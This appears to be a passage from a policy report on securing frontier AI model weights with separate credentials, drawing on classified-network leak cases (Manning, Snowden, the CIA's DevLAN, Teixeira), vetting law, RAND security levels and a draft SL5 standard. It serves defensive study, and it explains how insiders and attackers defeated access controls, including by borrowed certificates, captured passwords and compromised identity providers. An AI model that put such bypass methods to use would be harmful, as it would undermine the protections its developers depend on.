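Removing the malware took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped lead the networks' defense, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer after more than a month. Even separate networks are hard to defend without knowing what is connected to them.

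#### Manning's downloads

Chelsea Manning was an intelligence analyst in Iraq with a clearance and a SIPRNet account. Her job included downloading military reports and plotting them on maps. Between late 2009 and spring 2010, she copied thousands of these reports, 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and about 250,000 State Department cables to discs. She took the discs to her quarters and sent much of the material to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. These facts come from *United States v. Manning*, a 2018 decision by an Army appeals court.

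Nobody doubted that Manning's account was genuine, and she argued on appeal that she had been entitled to see the cables. The court upheld her computer crime conviction on the narrow ground that she had used an unauthorized program to copy files in bulk and bypass the State Department's normal portal. The judges wrote that if she had gone through the portal for each cable, "this would present a different issue".

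Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that a major factor in the leak was the large amount of data available on SIPRNet with little or no access control. Sites that did restrict access mostly relied on passwords, which were laborious to administer for thousands of people.

A token might have deterred Manning a little. She asked Julian Assange, the leader of WikiLeaks, for help using SIPRNet anonymously, which suggests she worried about being identified. Anonymity is harder when every login requires a certificate with the user's name on it. But a token would not have stopped her from reading anything her account could already open. Law enforcement learned of her admissions when a hacker she had confided in reported her.

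#### Reforms after WikiLeaks

The Defense Department's quickest response was to make copying harder. By March 2011, staff had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet computers. The rest kept it for operational reasons, under strict controls such as kiosks where two people had to be present. Security software reported each write to a disc or drive as it happened. These measures address both the 2008 infection and Manning's downloads more directly than a new login does.

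The leaks also made the existing plan to issue tokens more urgent and gave it a second purpose, monitoring insiders. In a statement reproduced in Infowarrior's *DISA charged with securing networks for all but two agencies*, DISA said officials had required hardware credentials on all federal Secret networks "in response to WikiLeaks", to "remove anonymity". SecureIDNews' *Air Force evaluating new SIPRNet smart card* (2012) also linked the cards to the leaks. The department was already testing tokens in June 2010, a month before WikiLeaks published the first large set of Manning's documents.

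Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that this approach had limits. With certificates, a system can restrict data by the user's role, so it can keep a financial analyst away from most intelligence. But the department would first have to define the roles and decide what each should see. An intelligence analyst, as Manning was, would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

The same officials told senators that Cyber Command was now monitoring SIPRNet for unusual behavior, and that knowledge of the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which made agency heads responsible for protecting classified information on their computer networks and required each agency to run a program to detect insider threats. It also created a National Insider Threat Task Force to help agencies.

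No leak of similar size from SIPRNet appears to have become public since Manning's. The tokens may be part of the reason, but so may the restrictions on discs, the monitoring, and Manning's 35-year sentence, which Obama later commuted. These changes came too close together for outsiders to separate their effects.

#### Snowden and a borrowed certificate

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of classified documents in 2013. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memorandum to Congress from the agency's legislative affairs director, describes how a colleague helped him. The colleague, a civilian employee, admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his PKI certificate to reach information on NSANet, the agency's internal classified network, although he knew the NSA had refused Snowden this access. The colleague also typed his certificate's password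 at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge.

Snowden later used the password to download more material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* (2014). He has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues into sharing them. Bauman did not report how many of the leaked documents came through the colleague's certificate.

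The limits on Snowden's own account worked until a colleague lent him another. Separate issuers could not have prevented this, because the certificate was genuine and came from the right authority.

If the private key had been on a card that the colleague took away with him, the captured password would have been of little use afterwards. Bauman wrote that the password gave Snowden even greater access, so the key may have been in a file, but the memorandum does not settle this. SIPRNet's rules on hardware tokens might have limited later misuse, but they would not have stopped a willing colleague from inserting his card and typing his PIN.

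The NSA revoked the colleague's clearance in November 2013, and he resigned in January 2014. It also ended a military member's and a contractor's access to its information and buildings.

#### The CIA's isolated development network

Engineers at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote hacking tools on a software development network called DevLAN, which was separate from the agency's main network. In spring 2016, an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools. The CIA's task force on the leak called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history.

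Parts of the task force's October 2017 report became public as evidence in the criminal case against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer. Senator Ron Wyden then published them in a letter to the director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2020). Schulte's lawyers denied that he was responsible, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020). A jury convicted him in 2022.

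The task force found four weaknesses in day-to-day security on DevLAN:

- Users shared administrator passwords.
- No effective controls limited the use of removable media.
- Most of the sensitive tools were not restricted to the people who needed them.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

A shared administrator password defeats much of the purpose of a credential system, because the network cannot identify which person is using it or restrict one user without restricting all of them. Someone who moves to another job still knows the password until somebody changes it. Even a network with a sound outer boundary can give everyone inside the same powers.

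The network's isolation also made the theft harder to discover. The CIA monitored its main system better but had been slow to extend that monitoring to separate networks, whose owners could largely decide how to police themselves. DevLAN had passed its security accreditation and met all the agency's requirements at the time, yet nearly five years after Executive Order 13587 it had no monitoring of user activity. A company that gives its weight enclave separate administrators could create the same gap if its security team cannot monitor activity inside the enclave.

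The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools and their source code. That folder was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. Frontier model weights are of similar size, so this case gives some support to RAND's expectation that large files are easier to protect.

#### Teixeira's authorized access

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From about February 2022, he posted classified information in a chat group on the social media platform Discord. He began with his own summaries, and by early 2023 he was posting photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty in 2024.

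Jack Teixeira needed a JWICS account to maintain the system, and the account also let him read intelligence on it. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) reported that some staff thought a clearance and access to the network entitled them to read anything on it. The inspector general disagreed, because computer specialists need access to the system but not to its intelligence content. The unit had made this distinction less clear by encouraging its specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

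Colleagues caught Teixeira reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and copying it onto a note that September. In October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 someone again saw him reading intelligence after supervisors had ordered him to stop. Three people in his unit knew enough that they were required to report him, but they deliberately did not give security officials the full facts. On night shifts he could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what he printed.

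Stronger logins would not have stopped Teixeira, who would have passed a second check because the account was his own. JWICS, the Top Secret network, still appears to have needed stronger logins. Wyden cited press reports that JWICS logins did not use a second factor, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official had said in August 2019 that the agency was looking to add support for one. If the reports were right, JWICS had a weaker login in 2019 than the Secret network.

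The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force also said it had reformed its procedures on access and need to know, calling clearance level and need to know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". Administrators can apply that distinction on a network by giving maintenance staff accounts that let them keep the system running but not open the documents. Separate credentials do not limit access this way unless someone also sets the permissions inside the network.

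### Insiders and outsiders

The incidents suggest that separate credentials can stop an outsider from logging in with stolen ordinary credentials, because the classified network does not accept them. Separate credentials do little about an authorized insider, who already has a valid login, or about an outsider who gets an insider to carry something in.

Separate credentials can still limit the number of insiders. Any SIPRNet user could have done some version of what Manning did, and a protected network with 300 users has less than a thousandth as many potential leakers. This benefit comes from keeping the list of accounts short, and separate enrollment makes it harder for the list to grow unnoticed. A company loses the benefit if it gives every engineer an enclave account for convenience.

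An outsider can also use a compromised insider account. Malware on an enclave user's protected workstation could use her access after she logs in, much as the 2008 program acted on machines in use. Its success would depend on how easily files or software can enter the protected network and on what each account can read and copy there.

Insiders can also weaken existing controls through poor practice, as Snowden's colleague and the CIA's engineers did. Cards would have made administrator passwords harder to share, since two people cannot easily use one card at the same time, but the CIA could have stopped the sharing without a separate network.

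### Successes and failures that stay secret

The strongest objection to drawing conclusions from these cases is that they are not a fair sample. The government would have little reason to announce that SIPRNet servers regularly reject stolen unclassified credentials, and strong reasons to conceal that a foreign service had used such credentials to get in. The 2008 infection was classified until Lynn wrote about it in 2010. He added that it was "not the only successful penetration" but did not say whether the others reached classified networks.

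Secrecy also skews the public record toward insiders who leak. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira became known because the documents they took appeared in public or because someone reported them. A spy who secretly passes files to a foreign government leaves no such public evidence. The CIA's task force admitted that if a state had stolen the DevLAN data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The number of known leakers is therefore poor evidence of how often outsiders succeed.

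The lack of any known breach through ordinary credentials is thus weak evidence that none has happened. If five such breaches had happened independently, and each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but what RAND's interviewees said about unpublished attacks makes a low rate plausible.

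A correctly configured SIPRNet server rejects a CAC, so part of the argument holds even without public records of such attempts. Outsiders cannot learn how often servers are misconfigured or how many attackers find another way in. The Defense Department has partly tested this, but DOT&E classified the details of the vulnerability found in 2016, so the public does not know whether it would have let an outsider in.

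## What rests on government authority and has no company equivalent

Premise 4 of the argument from precedent, that the protective parts of the classified system need no government powers, is true of the cryptography. Any company can run its own certificate authority, buy smart cards and set its servers to reject certificates from the ordinary network. But SIPRNet's registration staff also check each applicant's clearance and citizenship, the NSA approves the tokens, and a user who leaks can go to prison under laws written for state secrets.

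### Clearance investigations and continuous vetting

An applicant for a clearance fills in the SF-86, a long government questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, criminal record and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with government records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Lying on the form is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies on a company's form usually loses only the job.

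The government is also moving from reinvestigations at fixed intervals to continuous vetting, according to *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, which MacGlashing wrote for a company that sells software for this work. An early version was a Defense Department demonstration on about 100,000 people with security clearances. *Insider Threat Program Advances, Slowly* (Aftergood, 2015) described it as automated monitoring of government and commercial databases for warning signs such as criminal behavior or irregular finances. A company can buy the commercial data, but it cannot search intelligence files to learn whether an engineer has been meeting a foreign agent.

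A token shows that its holder is the person staff enrolled, and a clearance gives some reason to trust that person. Without clearances, separate credentials give less protection against a spy whom the company itself has hired and enrolled. Anthropic has already told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try, according to a filing quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

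It is hard to tell how much protection background investigations provide. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all had clearances, but they leaked to journalists, WikiLeaks or friends, so their cases are weak evidence of how well an investigation detects someone sent by a foreign service. The government does not publish how many spies it has turned away.

### Citizenship

On SIPRNet, only US citizens can hold trusted roles such as registration authority (RA) officer. The rule may exclude some people whom a foreign government could pressure through their passports or families. The test is crude, since all four of those leakers were citizens.

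A private employer generally cannot require its workers to be US citizens. *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, bans discrimination by national origin or citizenship status in hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee. The ban on citizenship discrimination covers "protected individuals", who include citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

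According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Unfair Immigration-related Employment Practices*, employers with three or fewer employees are exempt. Other employers may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it, or if the attorney general finds the requirement essential for doing business with the government. Each of these exceptions for larger employers depends on a government decision, which a company doesn't have when it writes its own citizens-only rule to protect its model weights.

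A company normally cannot reject a permanent resident for a job maintaining a weight enclave because the applicant is not a citizen. An engineer on a temporary H-1B visa is not a protected individual, so the ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover him. But the company still cannot reject him for coming from a particular country. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin in hiring and job assignments.

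Export law can force a company to treat foreign staff differently. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. US export rules do not count permanent residents or other protected individuals as foreign persons, so a company can usually comply without limiting access to citizens.

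A citizens-only rule would also shrink the talent pool. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so the rule would exclude a smaller share, but probably still a large one.

### Criminal law

The Espionage Act prohibits the unauthorized disclosure of national defense information, and a separate law prohibits the unauthorized removal of classified documents. Neither law requires prosecutors to show that anyone profited. A company's commercial model weights normally fall outside both laws, so the closest equivalent is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers trade secrets. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison.

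To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must show an intent to benefit a foreign government or to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. That would be harder to show against an employee who published weights on principle, as Manning did with diplomatic cables. The main federal computer crime law may not help, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break it merely by misusing files they are entitled to open. Trade secret law also requires a company to show that it took reasonable measures to keep its secret, and separate credentials would help it do so.

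The federal government also investigates insiders at AI companies. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. The charge is unproven, but it suggests that company staff have some reason to fear prosecution too.

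### Tokens, rooms and personnel records

NSA approval of a token means that an agency with its own experience of breaking into systems has examined it. A company cannot normally order such a test, but it can buy tokens that passed testing under FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic products. This difference probably matters little, because the Defense Department accepts commercial devices such as YubiKeys as a supplement on SIPRNet, and the NSA did not always follow its own certification process.

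Compartmented information belongs in rooms that a government official has accredited. The construction rules are public, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts them for AI companies. This draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that writes security requirements for such companies, calls for rooms with continuous walls, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. A company can therefore build the same room, but the draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve it, and the company wants the room open on time. Outside auditors could restore some independence. Government accreditation has limits too, since the CIA's DevLAN had passed it before the 2016 theft.

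Secure DEERS gives SIPRNet's registration staff a record of who belongs to the organization, and a company's personnel database can serve the same purpose. But the company builds its record from documents and references that applicants supply, and it has less government data to check them against, so an applicant can more easily maintain a false identity.

### Polygraphs, background checks and foreign offices

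Some intelligence agencies use polygraph tests to screen staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting them. The act exempts government employers, lets federal agencies test staff of some national security contractors, and allows private employers to request a test under strict conditions when investigating a specific loss. An AI company therefore cannot use polygraphs to select enclave staff. This restriction may not matter much, because the National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough for security screening.

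Companies may run background checks, but federal law requires them to get an applicant's written permission before buying a report on her and to show her the report before rejecting her because of it. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars questions about disabilities before a job offer, so a company cannot ask applicants the SF-86's mental health questions at that stage.

California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, also has a law on investigative reports by outside firms. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, and the applicant can request a copy of the report. Just Security reports that Tom Lyons, of an organization that works against economic espionage, told senators this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. An in-house team might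 avoid the rules for outside investigators, but some state privacy rules would still apply.

The rules also differ by country. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so rejecting applicants for their nationality is usually unlawful, with exceptions such as the one for proportionate measures to safeguard national security. The European Union's data protection regulation allows a company to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. A company with enclave users in San Francisco, London and Dublin could therefore give the same access to people it had vetted in three different ways.

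### The private substitute

Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on a person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", which is modeled on the government form but relies on sources a private employer can lawfully use. The requirements increase with the level:

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
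|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the applicant and references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving |

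Employees repeat screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they move to a higher level or monitoring produces a warning. Rescreening is more frequent than the in-person check for a SIPRNet token, which can remain valid for six years, but the government also watches for problems between checks.

The draft acknowledges that private vetting is "inherently limited" and says companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. The task force designed SL5 to withstand operations on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A background check based on public records and interviews is unlikely to expose an agent prepared by such an operation.

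To compensate for weaker vetting, the draft requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models. Suppose a company has ten weight custodians, each with a 1 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. If every operation needs two custodians, a thief needs at least two corrupt ones, and the chance of that is about 0.4 percent. If weaker vetting doubled the risk per person to 2 percent, that chance would still be only about 1.6 percent.

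These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that foreign services recruit custodians independently. In practice, a service that recruited one custodian might use him to find another. The draft also requires only one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian, so the other may have had less vetting. Even so, the example suggests that a two-person rule could reduce the risk more than better vetting would, and a company can adopt such a rule without government permission.

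### Becoming a cleared contractor

Private companies that do classified work join the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules cover clearances for both the company and its staff. An AI company might hope to use this program to have the government vet the people who handle its weights.

A company cannot nominate itself for a facility clearance. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a contracting agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and only when the company needs classified information to take part in a contract, an agreement or the competition for one. A person can get an individual clearance only if their duties require classified information and a US agency sponsors the application, according to RAND. Contractors may not request clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees.

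The clearance process can be slow. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment website. The agency does not publish a processing time. Under a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company with a facility clearance may see classified information but cannot store it until the government has also approved its safeguards.

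The program would not cover the company's own commercial weights. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) protects classified information that contractors receive or develop. Executive Order 13526 lets the government classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money for commercial customers do not normally qualify. A version trained on classified data for an agency probably would, but its protection would not extend to the original.

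The company could still benefit indirectly if an engineer who works in the weight enclave also has a clearance for a defense contract. Cleared staff must report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and government agencies analyze the reports for threats. But the contract determines who gets a clearance, so many of the people with access to the weights could remain outside this system. Noncitizens can receive only limited access to classified information, in rare cases.

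### AI models on classified networks

AI companies now supply models for classified work. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said that national security agencies were already using them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Defense Department's classified networks.

On Secret networks, the government issues the credentials, because the Committee on National Security Systems requires systems there to use the NSS PKI. An officer using a model on SIPRNet would log in with her SIPRNet token and account. A company engineer maintaining the model there would need a clearance and a government-issued credential, because her company login would not work. These examples are inferred from the general rule, because the agencies do not appear to have published how users log in to particular AI systems. The general rule for Top Secret networks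 is not public.

The government also wants control over the models themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. It also orders exchanges through which agencies can share models across several enclaves.

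Government credentials protect only the copies of a model on government networks. If the company keeps the same model on its own servers behind ordinary single sign-on, a thief can target those servers instead. For the company's security team, classified deployments are therefore useful mainly as practice in working under separate credentials.

### Should the government vet AI company staff?

NSPM-11 offers AI companies a route to government security help that does not require a facility clearance. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October 2026. The help may include threat intelligence, joint security tests and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not entitle companies to this help or create a new clearance for their staff.

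The main argument for government vetting is that the government has information no company can obtain. In the Alfozan case, according to the court filing described by The Indian Express, a member of the Saudi royal family often communicated with Alfozan and wanted him to join a planned AI company in Saudi Arabia. If the account is accurate, an intelligence agency might have known about the contact before OpenAI did. Government involvement could also ease the problem with California law if, as Just Security suggests, agencies kept the sensitive information and gave the company only a recommendation on access.

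Others want a larger government role. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program to protect AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five parts. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, argued in 2025 that a secure AI program needs cleared staff. The site has a commercial interest in demand for clearances.

One objection is that access controls would do more. Some OpenAI employees had warned for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. After the Alfozan case, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. A company can impose these limits without the government, and they also apply to people who passed their vetting honestly and changed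 their minds later.

Government vetting could also give officials leverage over a company. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, subject to temporary waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this rule to a legal battle between the Pentagon and an AI company. If a company's staff had clearances only because of a contract, ending the contract would remove the basis for those clearances. A dispute over how the military may use a model could then leave the company short of people allowed to handle its weights.

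If an agency recommends against an employee on the basis of secret information, she may be unable to correct a mistake. Strict rules could also drive foreign researchers to competitors abroad. Just Security therefore recommends basing the checks on each person's level of access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, while people who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Contacts and conduct would count for more than nationality. Chinese nationals would remain a difficult case, because export rules on military technology deny them licenses as a matter of policy.

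Delay may become a weaker objection to background checks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA was using AI to make small decisions in background checks and pass the results to a human. The agency itself is the source of the claimed time saving, and faster processing would not be evidence that the checks catch more spies.

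The case for government vetting is strongest for the few people who could copy a model's weights. Agencies could warn a company about one of them without deciding whom it employs. The company would still need its own two-person rule and access limits, because the agencies will miss some people who pose a risk and could withdraw their help.

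## What AI security standards and AI companies now say about separate credentials

RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues both call for isolating model weights, but neither specifies who should issue the logins. None of RAND's levels calls for a second credential issuer, and the draft's section on authentication covers chips but not people. AI companies have described some of their safeguards for weights but have published little about the systems that issue staff logins.

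### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND's levels are cumulative, so an organization at SL3 also carries out the measures for SL1 and SL2. One SL1 measure is single sign-on, which RAND includes because fewer ways to log in give attackers fewer places to try. That reasoning counts against a second login system, but RAND applies the measure to "corporate systems" and lists it apart from the measures for the weights themselves. A company could therefore use single sign-on for everything else and still put its weights behind a separate credential issuer.

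At SL2, staff who work with the weights, or with code that can reach them, must use a hardware security key for every action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. Someone who stole a session token, as in the Okta breach, would soon need the key as well.

The main limits on access begin at SL3:

| Level | People | Isolation | Data that may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy the weights | A few central locations, on machines with no less secure uses | For output-limited access, for example under 1% of the weights' size a year |
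| SL4 | The same caps | Physically separate systems with a few defined connections | For example, 5% of the weights' size a year across all connections, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | The same caps, and nobody works on the system alone | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof hardware that never releases the weights | From the isolated network, at most 50 GB a month |

The limits on outgoing data still apply when an attacker has a valid login. For SL3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher and a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. An attacker with one hijacked account would need 1,000 months to copy a 1 TB model. An attacker who controlled the identity provider that authenticates all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could still be dangerous and advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least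 ten times smaller, which cuts the 20 months to two or less. The quota therefore protects much better against the theft of one login than against a compromise of the whole login system. Monitoring might catch either attack before the copy is complete.

Two-person approval has a similar weakness. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, but an attacker who controls two employees' devices could propose a change from one and approve it from the other. SL4 therefore delays changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, which gives other staff time to notice and block them.

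At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering the keys that decrypt the weights. SIPRNet's rules, by contrast, require issuers to keep copies of users' encryption keys so that agencies can still read old email. A recovery system for weights would give attackers another way to get them. A company could guard against losing a key by keeping a second copy of the weights encrypted with a different key, although each extra copy is another target.

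### Layers that share a login

RAND's rule on independent layers is the measure closest to credential separation. A company needs two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer must stay secure even if all the others fail completely.

Suppose a company protects its weights with a restricted network, a permissions system on the storage servers and a tool that requires a colleague's approval. If these three layers all rely on the same identity provider, the company has only one independent layer, because an attacker who controls the provider can join the network, give himself permission and approve his own request from a colleague's account.

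A company that takes the rule literally therefore needs at least one layer that does not depend on its ordinary identity provider. Separate credentials would provide that layer, but the rule does not require them, because a cable too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time would also satisfy it.

At SL5, RAND also asks for protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information. On JWICS, that protection includes a separate PKI. RAND refers companies to the government's construction rules for secure rooms and advises them to consult government bodies about the rest, so it is unclear whether RAND meant equivalent protection to include separate logins.

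These levels are based on expert judgment. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some argued for the low tens. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

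### Separate compartments for research methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, adapts the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make a company's models better. These "insights" are harder to isolate than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The report's main recommendation is to divide them into compartments, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't get everything.

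Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary AI company. At insight security level 1 (ISL1), it has single sign-on, a second login factor and encrypted communications, but any employee can read any team's repository. An attacker who steals one employee's login can therefore read the training methods of every team. The higher levels add barriers:

- **ISL2:** teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it.
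- **ISL3:** the company's identity and access system enforces a list of authorized people for each compartment.
- **ISL4:** each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own key management service.
- **ISL5:** the most sensitive compartments are physically isolated, and their staff work in only one.

The barrier at ISL3 is only as strong as the identity system, because an intruder with administrator rights in that system could add one account to every list. Separate encryption keys at ISL4 help less than they appear to if one directory still controls who may use each key.

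Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this at ISL4 by telling companies to reduce or eliminate databases, file systems and services that sensitive compartments share. An identity provider is such a service, although they do not single it out. A company that fully applied this advice would have something close to SIPRNet's separate credential system for each compartment.

They also warn that internal AI tools can reveal a compartment's contents to people who aren't authorized to see them. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, an employee may be able to use it to learn about a project whose files he cannot open. Separate logins for employees would not prevent this unless the company also restricted the assistant's access.

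This evidence is also expert opinion, from eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants. The participants rated exposed credentials as a feasible way for even amateurs to get in.

### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside

Thiergart and colleagues describe an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network, where companies would develop, train and internally run their models. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal work than for sale. A company that sold access to the same model would need separate, equally strong protection for the copies that serve customers.

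The network may cover several sites. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data. This resembles the two encrypted tunnels that carry Secret traffic over unprotected networks.

Each weight enclave sits inside this network and occupies a single building. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong there, and they run only code that the company has tested and signed. Staff may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Experiments that AI models design run elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined environments. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's edge is meant to stop anyone from sending the weights out, even if other defenses fail. Larger authorized transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

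Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Moving everything on physical media might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

A workstation on an air-gapped network cannot reach the login page of a cloud identity provider, so the company has to run a login service inside the network. A session token stolen from the cloud identity provider would be useless there.

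The company could still use the same certificate issuer for both networks. A server can check a certificate's signature offline if it has the root's public key, so administrators could make the isolated servers trust the company's ordinary certificate authority. They could also copy the list of users from the corporate directory. These shortcuts would let a forged certificate or a false user record from the ordinary network work on the protected one. An attacker would still need someone inside a guarded room to use either, much as a thief with a stolen CAC would first have to reach a SIPRNet workstation.

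### Why the draft covers chips and not people

The draft is a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. Its section on identification and authentication contains one control, IA-3, which concerns devices. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models:

1. Each accelerator has an identity based on a key that its hardware protects.
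2. When it starts up, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key.
3. Another accelerator, or the owner of some data, checks the signature and the record before sending anything.

Verifying the chip's identity does not depend on the computer that hosts it, so an intruder who controls the computer cannot pass off a different device as the chip. Commercial chips do not yet meet all of the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks.

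The draft leaves out human users because it covers only measures that take years to arrange. Chip makers have to design in security features before manufacturing, for example, and secure buildings take a long time to build. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A login system for a few hundred people could plausibly fit into those six months, although SIPRNet's experience suggests ordering and testing the cards earlier. Thiergart and colleagues also state that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, so the omission is not evidence that they rejected separate credentials.

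The draft's two-person rule for critical operations on the weights does affect how people prove who they are. The company can enforce the rule with an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people. An attacker who compromised the login system and could log in as both people could complete the workflow, but he would still lack the key halves held on their own devices.

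### What Impact Level 6 would add

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information up to Secret. Impact Level 6 incorporates FedRAMP High, a demanding security baseline for federal cloud services, and CNSSI 1253, the Committee on National Security Systems' instruction for choosing security controls on classified and other national security systems.

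The committee's requirement to use the NSS PKI on Secret systems presumably applies to user credentials, so a Defense Department employee would log in to an Impact Level 6 service with a SIPRNet token. Individual services may have special arrangements for their own administrators.

A company cannot adopt that requirement unchanged, because the NSS PKI does not issue certificates for commercial networks. The draft replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information" and clearances with the company's own vetting level, but it does not yet name a substitute for the NSS PKI.

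A later version could require a certificate authority that serves only the protected network, which would preserve the separation. It could instead require hardware tokens and let the company choose the issuer. A company could then comply by giving its staff high-quality smart cards from its ordinary issuer, but an attacker who took over that issuer could create cards for the protected network.

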